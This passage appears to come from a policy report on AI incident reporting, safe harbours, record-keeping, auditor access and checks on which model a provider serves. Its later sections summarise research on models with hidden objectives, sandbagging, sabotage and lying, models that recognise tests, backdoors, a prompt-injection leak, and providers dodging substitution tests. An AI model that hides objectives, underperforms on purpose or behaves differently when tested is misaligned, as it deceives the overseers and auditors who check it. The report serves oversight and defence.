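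### What happened after data breaches

Ordinary data breaches provide better evidence, because companies have been disclosing them for more than twenty years. Several researchers have compared share prices after a breach announcement with the prices expected from movements in the wider market. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) also found a loss on the day of the announcement, but it soon shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

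*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) comes closest to testing the choice in the illustration. It compares attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month of discovery for the withheld ones. If those were the only costs, silence would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was below about 19%.

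That figure is probably too low. The evidence suggested that companies had withheld the more severe attacks, so part of the larger fall reflects the damage rather than the concealment. The study also could not include the cases where silence worked, because nobody discovered those attacks.

Disclosure can help the public even when it is unpleasant for the company. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different times at which US states adopted breach notification laws to measure the laws' effect. From identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. This benefit is modest, perhaps because notices arrive after the data is stolen and many recipients do nothing. The laws may have worked by alerting consumers,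 by pushing companies to improve their security, or both.

People warned that their card number has leaked can cancel the card, but a warning about an AI incident may not give the public anything so simple to do. They can do little, for example, about an agent that has escaped from a test.

### AI incidents in securities filings

US-listed companies must describe their material risks in their annual reports, and investors can sue over misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings cover the harms AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders who checked samples mostly agreed with the labels.

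For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event, and they checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk.

| When the filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies' filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that can cost them money. A driver who crashes can sue a carmaker, and Tesla had warned about the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. When changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, it was much less clear who could make Alphabet pay,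 and its filings did not mention that kind of harm.

Coverage has improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in company filings falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the new text is often generic, and companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. When a company had already warned about the type of risk involved in an incident, it usually left the warning unchanged afterwards or revised it without adding anything about the risk.

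Every incident in the study was already in a public database, mostly because journalists had written about it, and a small incident at a huge company may not matter to investors. The study therefore does not show that companies hid half of their incidents. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any listed company except Alphabet.

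The results complicate the case against lawsuits, because fear of being sued seems to encourage companies to publish general warnings, which can protect them in court. But it also discourages them from admitting specific failures. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend that public authorities hold companies to account for harms to society, for instance through fines. That would probably produce more warnings, but it could also make companies more reluctant to describe individual incidents.

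### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach to the airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA has no power to punish them. It removes identifying details before adding a report to a database, and it sends the person who filed the report a slip as proof.

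A pilot who reports breaking a rule also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

The separation between NASA and the FAA matters because a reporting system has difficulty serving both learning and accountability. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and concluded that few systems pursue both goals. They suggest that AI might need separate systems, one for companies to share lessons and another for citizens to report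 harms that regulators could investigate.

European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends a similar approach for the AI Act's reporting duties. The aviation law requires authorities to remove identifying details and follows a principle called "just culture", under which people are not punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for gross negligence.

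The analogy with AI is weak in several places:

- **Who reports.** NASA's system protects individuals who might lose their licences. AI incident reports mostly come from companies, which have lawyers and shareholders to consider.
- **Anonymity.** There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few developers of the most advanced models. A report about a model that filed visa applications would identify its developer to anyone who follows the news. Removing enough detail to prevent this could also remove the lesson.
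- **Visibility.** An airline cannot hide a crash, so it has a strong interest in learning about near misses. An AI company may be able to hide a serious incident as well as a minor one.
- **Oversight.** The FAA licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and can ground both. US developers do not need a licence to release a model, so a promise of leniency is worth less to them.

Another FAA programme is a closer match for AI companies. An airline that finds it has broken a rule can usually avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency learns of it from another source, and fixes the problem permanently. The airline therefore has a reason to report early, and the FAA can check that the airline fixes the problem.

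AI has no equivalent of NASA's system yet. After the Hugging Face breach, more than 120 organisations backed SAFE, a proposed framework for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. A company would notify affected organisations immediately, file a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. But *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter article from TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, observes that SAFE offers no legal protection and has no independent body to hold the reports.

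### Testing the proposed remedies

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations, including reporting near misses, protecting companies that report early, preserving evidence and checking that companies carry out repairs. Bommasani and colleagues proposed some similar measures for California in June 2025.

GovAI wants laws to require reports of near misses and to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. Bommasani and colleagues instead recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after regular reviews, because overly broad criteria in other fields had made useful reports hard to find. The events of 2026 support GovAI's position. According to GovAI's brief, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, so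 the state's narrow definition missed one of the most informative incidents of the year.

A duty to report near misses will be hard to enforce. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will discover a near miss, and that reporting it would cost $100,000. Silence is cheaper unless getting caught would cost more than $10 million. A short, confidential form that costs $5,000 to complete would lower that figure to $500,000. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also suggests offering liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators to companies that disclose near misses.

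GovAI recommends pilot schemes to test safe harbours for early, candid reports. In the Philadelphia and Medicare cases, both companies finished investigating before they told the affected party. Protection that depended on notice within three days would have given them a reason to give notice sooner. It might also have encouraged them to search their records earlier, because companies have a reason to avoid checking old logs when they fear what they will find.

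A White House memo dated 7 December 2026 gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report cyber threats voluntarily and to propose ways of reducing the companies' liability, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies would still have to fix the flaws they report. Agencies can soften their own rules, but Congress would generally have to pass a law to protect companies from private lawsuits.

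One such law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protected companies that shared information about threats. Stan writes that its protections lapsed in January 2026, while Constantin wrote in November that the law would expire in December. Either way, companies cannot count on it in 2027 unless Congress renews it.

Rules on keeping evidence would make concealment harder. Anthropic found the false police tip only by going back through old records, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have missed it. GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve. SAFE already lists nine categories, including prompts, the actions an agent took and any human approvals, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*. But plaintiffs can use these records as well as investigators, so companies will resist keeping them unless they get some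 protection in return.

GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. In the illustration, this raises the chance of discovery, because a website owner who finds strange submissions could work out whose agent sent them. The company would then have less to gain from waiting.

Follow-up is the most expensive of these remedies, but without it a company could earn legal protection by sending an email that nobody reads. GovAI wants developers to plan their repairs, authorities to check them, and independent investigators to examine the most serious incidents and near misses, all of which takes skilled staff. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. They also warn that people often ignore even mandatory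 reporting rules, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines.

### Whether protection shields negligence

Critics can object that safe harbours reward the wrong companies. A developer might ignore warnings, deploy an unsafe agent, and then file a confidential report to escape punishment. The public would not hear about the incident, and careful competitors would have spent money on precautions for nothing.

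One reply is to make protection conditional. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues describe reduce penalties for organisations that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. They can exclude serious or bad-faith cases. AI safe harbours could also copy the FAA's limits on repeat violations, so that a company that reported the same failure every few months would lose its protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that developers who join a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

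Conditions on the protection offered to companies that report incidents can discourage reporting. A company that cannot tell in advance whether a regulator will call its mistake negligent cannot rely on the protection and may stay silent. Companies can more easily predict whether they will meet a clear test, such as a deadline for the first notice, than whether a regulator will decide they acted in good faith.

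Another reply is that a law can protect the report without protecting the conduct it describes. A court could refuse to admit the company's confidential report as evidence but still let victims' lawyers obtain the original logs. The company would be no worse off for having reported, and anyone able to prove negligence from other evidence could still do so.

Defenders of safe harbours also argue that an incident cannot be punished unless someone knows about it. This argument is persuasive for near misses, which outsiders would rarely discover. It is much weaker for incidents that have already harmed people, because victims may come forward and have a claim to compensation.

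In the illustration, the safe harbour saved the company $6 million. Victims lose nothing if that money would have gone on fines and legal fees, but they bear the cost if it would have been paid to them as compensation. A fairer version would reduce regulators' penalties but preserve victims' right to receive notice and to sue. If that saved the company only $3 million, disclosure would cost $7 million and the threshold would be 17.5%. The incentive to disclose would be weaker than under the full safe harbour, but the threshold would still be well below the original 25%.

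## Keeping records and giving auditors enough access

A safe harbour may persuade a company to admit an incident, but outsiders can check the admission only against records the company made at the time. Auditors also need those records, and enough access to the model to test claims they cannot check from documents alone.

### Records to prepare before an audit

Companies often learn after an incident that they lack the evidence to explain it. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) lists records that customers of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services tend to lack, including logs of prompts and replies, model version histories, and traces of agents' decisions, none of which can be recreated afterwards.

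Most of the records that an auditor needs are also useful to an investigator.

| Record | What an auditor can check | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers | Whether a test result applies to the system customers use | Work out which version misbehaved and who else was using it |
| Old versions of the model | Whether the company's published results hold up when someone repeats the tests | Rerun the incident and see whether a repair would have prevented it |
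| Activity logs | Whether safeguards worked as the company claims | Reconstruct what an agent read and did |
| Data provenance (where training data came from and how the company filtered it) | Whether the company excluded the data it says it excluded | Trace a behaviour to poisoned or mistaken data |
| Test results, including failed runs | Whether the company published only its best results | See whether staff already knew of the problem |
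| Incident files | Whether public disclosures are complete | Find earlier cases of the same failure |
| A list of responsible staff | Whether daily practice matches the written policy | Ask why somebody changed a setting |

A version identifier should cover more than the model's name. The same model can behave differently with another system prompt (its standing instructions), another filter or an extra tool, so the company needs to record each of these and the date it changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds. An identifier does not prove that the company is serving that model, so checking this requires separate methods.

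Auditors may need to repeat a test on an old version of a model after the company has released a newer one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that continued access to replaced models makes this possible and stops developers from reporting only their best runs. A deployer that rents a model cannot keep a copy, so it should ask the developer how long old versions will stay available.

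The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends that activity logs include the time, who or what made the request, the full input and output, the model version, any documents the system retrieved and any tools it called. A shared session number links entries from different services. The company has to save the original output because the model may answer the same prompt differently next time.

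The retrieved documents matter in cases like the online marketplace's leak. A log of only the assistant's replies would show that it had sent out sellers' licence numbers, but not the product review that contained the instruction to do so.

Engineers can also destroy evidence while stopping an incident. Deleting the planted review or resetting the assistant's memory might end the leak but also remove the best proof of its cause. The Coalition for Secure AI advises copying the evidence first, including the model's weights and any database the assistant searches. It also recommends tracking which users' messages enter future training data, since an attacker's text could otherwise influence the next model.

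### Making logs hard to alter

An employee who can edit a log can remove an embarrassing entry. One common protection uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from text. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint.

Each new log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody later alters entry 500, its fingerprint will no longer match the copy stored in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the fingerprints in every later entry. The company can rule this out by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day. An auditor who holds those fingerprints can recalculate the chain and detect any change, without having received any customer's messages in advance.

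Chaining log entries protects them only after they are written. If an agent's action never reached the log, the chain will still look intact. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with records from other systems, such as web server logs and bills for using the model.

### How long to keep records

Saul advises companies to keep logs for at least the average time they take to detect an incident. This is a useful minimum, but it is too short for incidents that take longer than average to detect. The false police tip took 72 days to detect and the Medicare breach took at most 54, so the average is at most 63 days. A company that kept its logs for only 63 days would have lost the record of the false tip before it was detected.

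Keeping full logs for years creates a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and often lets people demand its deletion. Attackers could also steal the logs. The marketplace's record of its leak, for example, would contain a second copy of the sellers' licence numbers.

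A company can reduce the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. It might delete the text of conversations after six months but keep times, versions and tool calls for two years. When it suspects an incident, it can pause deletion for the affected records only. It can keep the fingerprints of deleted text, so deletion need not break the chain. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends setting these periods while designing the system, because storage is limited.

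Another option is to keep a random 1% of conversations for longer. This works for common failures. If an assistant fails 1,000 times a day, the sample will contain about ten failures from each day. But a single event, such as the false tip, would have a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. Companies should therefore keep a record of every action an agent takes on an outside system, even if they keep only a sample of ordinary chats.

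### What each level of access allows

In January 2024, most outside auditors of leading AI systems could only send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explained why audits limited to this black-box access miss important problems. A model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all. For example, an auditor could send a million ordinary prompts without finding a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A black-box auditor also cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

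Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defended black-box access as the minimum for every audit. This access shows what the system does, does not require the company to reveal its methods, costs relatively little, and lets an auditor run the same test on very different systems. They accepted that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice. Neither of the two papers treats outputs as enough for every purpose, so they disagree less than their emphasis suggests.

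**Black-box access** can mean several things. Charnock and colleagues include access to a version of the model without safety training, to the model's written reasoning, and to a version with its filters switched off. These help an auditor tell whether a model is refusing to explain how to make a weapon or is unable to.

Output probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model answers "yes" to a question when it should answer "no". If the probability of "yes" is 0.1%, the auditor can read this from a single query, whereas estimating it from sampled answers might take thousands. The advantage is smaller when the failure could be worded in many ways.

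**White-box access** covers a model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Auditors can use them to search for inputs that cause a failure instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class some forms of it as "grey-box", a middle category. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do, not just name the access level.

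Access to training data lets an auditor trace a behaviour to its source and check whether the data contained test questions, which would inflate the model's scores.

**Internal documents** show how the company tests its models and makes decisions. They need enough detail for auditors to check the company's claims. OpenAI once gave METR a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full test transcripts would have let METR check this for itself.

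Giving auditors deeper access creates security risks. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size, for instance, and leaked weights would let someone else run the model. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors can run almost any analysis on the developer's computers but cannot copy the weights.

Charnock and colleagues combine the kinds of access into three levels:

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suited to |
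|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Basic | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities and fine-tuning | Adds detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds full white-box access | Adds details of training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

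One analysis interprets the EU's Code of Practice as requiring at least AL1 access and considers AL2 feasible for companies. Actual access has fallen short. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and as of January 2026 there was no public evidence that any outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor must trust the company. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

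### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies resist giving auditors access, so it matters whether more queries or computing power could make up for limited access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested this by simulating auditors. Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learned to carry out one audit task from examples with known answers. The researchers varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it received and how large it was, using its size to represent the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

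| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Detect when a developer passes off the response to one input as the response to another | Detect when a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
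| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, if a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. The researchers measured how far the probe's estimate was from the true gap. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

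The other two tasks use a measure called AUROC. The probe gives each reply a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four ways to pair a lie with an honest reply, the lie scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75.

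In the manipulation task, a probe given only the model's prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. A "yes" or "no" alone doesn't show which input produced it. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, so many manipulated responses remained hard to detect. For probes given more than the prediction, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

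For the lie task, the researchers used transcripts in which a language model judged whether a statement was true, with instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
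| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, probes given 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored slightly higher than probes given 3,000 transcripts and no layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule on access that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

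The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions and choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. On the second kind, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra access and data sometimes made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise signs of an instruction to lie, which are missing when a model lies for another reason.

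When lies are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can give an auditor mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 replies, it will flag 90 of the 100 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct.

The simulations have other limits. The probes learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. Most of the audited models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the experiment with language models covered one task. The paper's contour plots show the best of 64 runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance, although a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The study also did not vary access to training data, documents or logs.

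Still, the results are useful for negotiating access. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, with little loss. That offer would not help an auditor who suspects the company of substituting responses. Charnock and colleagues had also doubted that one kind of access could replace another, because some backdoors are very hard to find without white-box access even if the auditor has all the training data.

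Investigators do not always get even black-box access. Goyal and colleagues note that outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not query the main model involved. This made the existing records of the agents' actions especially important.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game to test whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit known biases in its reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective then had to find it.

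*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the auditing game succeeded. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The team that failed could use the model only through an ordinary interface, without the weights or the training data, so the game alone does not show how much each one helped.

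Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay of the game with AI agents as auditors. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it became fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the objective. But the researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

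Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with the best method, in which a helper model wrote many varied texts and the audited model continued them without the usual chat format. This method requires control over the raw input but no access to the model's internals.

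White-box tools did less well, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence, but the agent misread it or followed a false lead. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so the result may reflect the auditor's skill more than the value of white-box access. The models hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. The average success rate on these models across all tools was also about 22%.

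Auditors do even worse when a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify which of five models deliberately underperformed on tests. When they could inspect the models' internals, they classified only one model correctly. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved harmless models too.

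*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A researcher working with an auditing agent had two hours to determine which of five models would sabotage Anthropic's work. Three would, and the researcher classified all five correctly. The agent alone identified only one saboteur. Its summaries left out clear evidence that the researcher found by reading the most suspicious transcripts, so auditors should ask for transcripts as well as summaries. The task was easier than the others because nobody had trained these models to hide the sabotage.

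Success in auditing games may depend on how often the test models mention their planted biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with such biases. Black-box auditors found the bias more often in models that mentioned it more often, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect correlation). A method that works on models like these could fail on one that doesn't mention its bias.

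### What 3,000 clean tests show

If an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate *p* is no higher than about 0.1%. The calculation is the same as for a repaired flaw: (1 − *p*)^3,000 equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.001. At that rate, a product with a million uses a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day.

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean tests.

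| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Up to 1 |

The true failure rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. An auditor would have to run more than one test every second, day and night, to finish three million in 20 business days, or four weeks. Software could do this if the developer lifted its usual query limits, but somebody would have to check that the software graded the answers correctly. If it recognised only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests would be 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

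Cen and Alur compare an audit to a court case, in which the result depends on who has to prove what. If the auditor presumes the model meets a 0.1% limit until tests show otherwise, a developer could pass after ten clean tests. If the auditor presumes it does not, the developer needs about 3,000. For a serious failure, it is better to presume the model does not meet the limit, because the opposite presumption rewards a developer for allowing very little testing.

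The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Three thousand versions of the same question are not independent tests, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) adds that some models can recognise tests and suppress bad behaviour during them. For such a model, even three million clean tests might reveal little about its behaviour in real use. The paper recommends checking whether the model's activations show that it can distinguish tests from real use, which requires white-box access.

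### The least access that can answer each question

The table gives a starting point for deciding what to request. More access may still make an answer more reliable.

| Audit question | Least access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system fail on a particular kind of request? | Black-box, with enough queries | Rare failures need very large samples |
| Do its average decisions differ between two groups? | Black-box, with enough queries and computing power | The test cases must resemble the real population |
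| Does the model refuse, or does a filter block the answer? | Black-box, with the filter switched off | Shows nothing about inputs the auditor did not try |
| How likely is one specific wrong answer to a given prompt? | Output probabilities | Harder if the answer could take many wordings |
| Did the developer substitute the response to another input? | The raw score behind the prediction | Internal layers help, but detection remains unreliable |
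| Is a reply a lie? | Reply text for some models; one internal layer for better results | Detectors may fail on unfamiliar lies |
| Is the model hiding a dangerous ability? | Fine-tuning | Training may also improve a model that was hiding nothing |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Black-box with control of the raw input; training data for harder cases | A failed search does not show that there is none |
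| Did the company exclude the data it says it excluded? | Training data and provenance records | The records may be incomplete |
| What did an agent do during an incident? | Activity logs | Logs omit whatever the company did not record |
| Did the company disclose every serious incident? | Incident files, logs and staff interviews | Nobody can report an incident that nobody detected |

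## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Audit findings can go out of date when a company changes its model, instructions or tools. The version identifier in the company's records shows only what the company says it is running, and the company may have compressed the model to save money or replaced it with a cheaper one.

### Honest drift and deliberate substitution

*Model substitution* means running a different model from the one the provider advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list the usual substitutes: a smaller model, a model from another family, a version of the advertised model with extra training, or a *quantised* copy, which stores the same weights less precisely and costs less to run. A provider may substitute a model to increase its profit, or because the advertised model is overloaded and another has spare capacity.

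An honest provider's outputs also change. The provider may add a default system prompt, install new serving software, or raise or lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. Even with the randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues never got exactly the same replies from commercial services as from their own copies of the same open models.

A compressed model needs new tests whether the provider announced the change or hid it, so motive doesn't affect whether an audit still holds. Motive does affect the remedy, since an honest provider can rerun the tests, while a dishonest one may owe its customers refunds. Evidence of motive is more likely to be in routing rules, change logs and bills than in the model's replies.

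The table compares four ways to check which model is running.

| Check | What it can prove | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison of outputs | The replies differ from a reference by more than chance would explain | The reference is genuine, and the provider does not recognise the test | Often under $1 per audit |
| Cryptographic fingerprint of the weights | A file is identical to the audited one | The service actually runs that file | Minutes of computing |
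| Attestation by secure hardware | A machine started with the approved software and model | The chip's maker is honest, and nobody has tampered with the machine | Under 3% of throughput in one test on a busy server |
| Cryptographic proof of an output (a *zero-knowledge proof* if it also hides the model) | A particular model produced a particular reply | The cryptography and the proof software are sound | 41 to 50 times the computing time of the reply in one 2026 system |

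### Comparing outputs

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects ten replies to each prompt from each. A program lines up pairs of replies and counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of one). If replies from the same source match noticeably more often than replies from different sources, the two models probably differ. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the program can shuffle the source labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

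In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real change, such as quantisation, about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed as much as a different model would. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the outputs.

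A provider can defeat this test by substituting only some of the replies. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of replies from a quantised model and the rest from the original, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would wrongly flag an honest provider. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Deeper access might not solve this, because Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors often missed swapped responses even when they could see a model's internals.

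Newer tests are designed to allow for changes that an honest service might make. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. A change of temperature makes the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for that. It then counts the replies that are still unusually surprising, because a substitute model tends to produce a few very unlikely ones. With 200 requests costing less than $0.16, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, detected none of the 10% substitution when adjusted to tolerate the same honest changes.

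The new method still failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the advertised model's previous release, served from the developer's own platform. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

Tests for model substitution can mistake some changes in a model's settings for a different model. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it flagged 61% of changes in how much the model reasoned before answering. Customers may want to know about changes in reasoning too, since shorter reasoning saves the provider money.

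Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Using a program that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions, they found that 11 of 24 services from three resellers appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. In trials with known answers, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. The results do not establish that the resellers intended to deceive anyone, since their own suppliers may have misled them.

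Identifying the model is not enough, as one result shows. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a medical exam through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the program identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Either the program was wrong or something else in the service had made the answers much worse, and a hospital would get bad answers in both cases.

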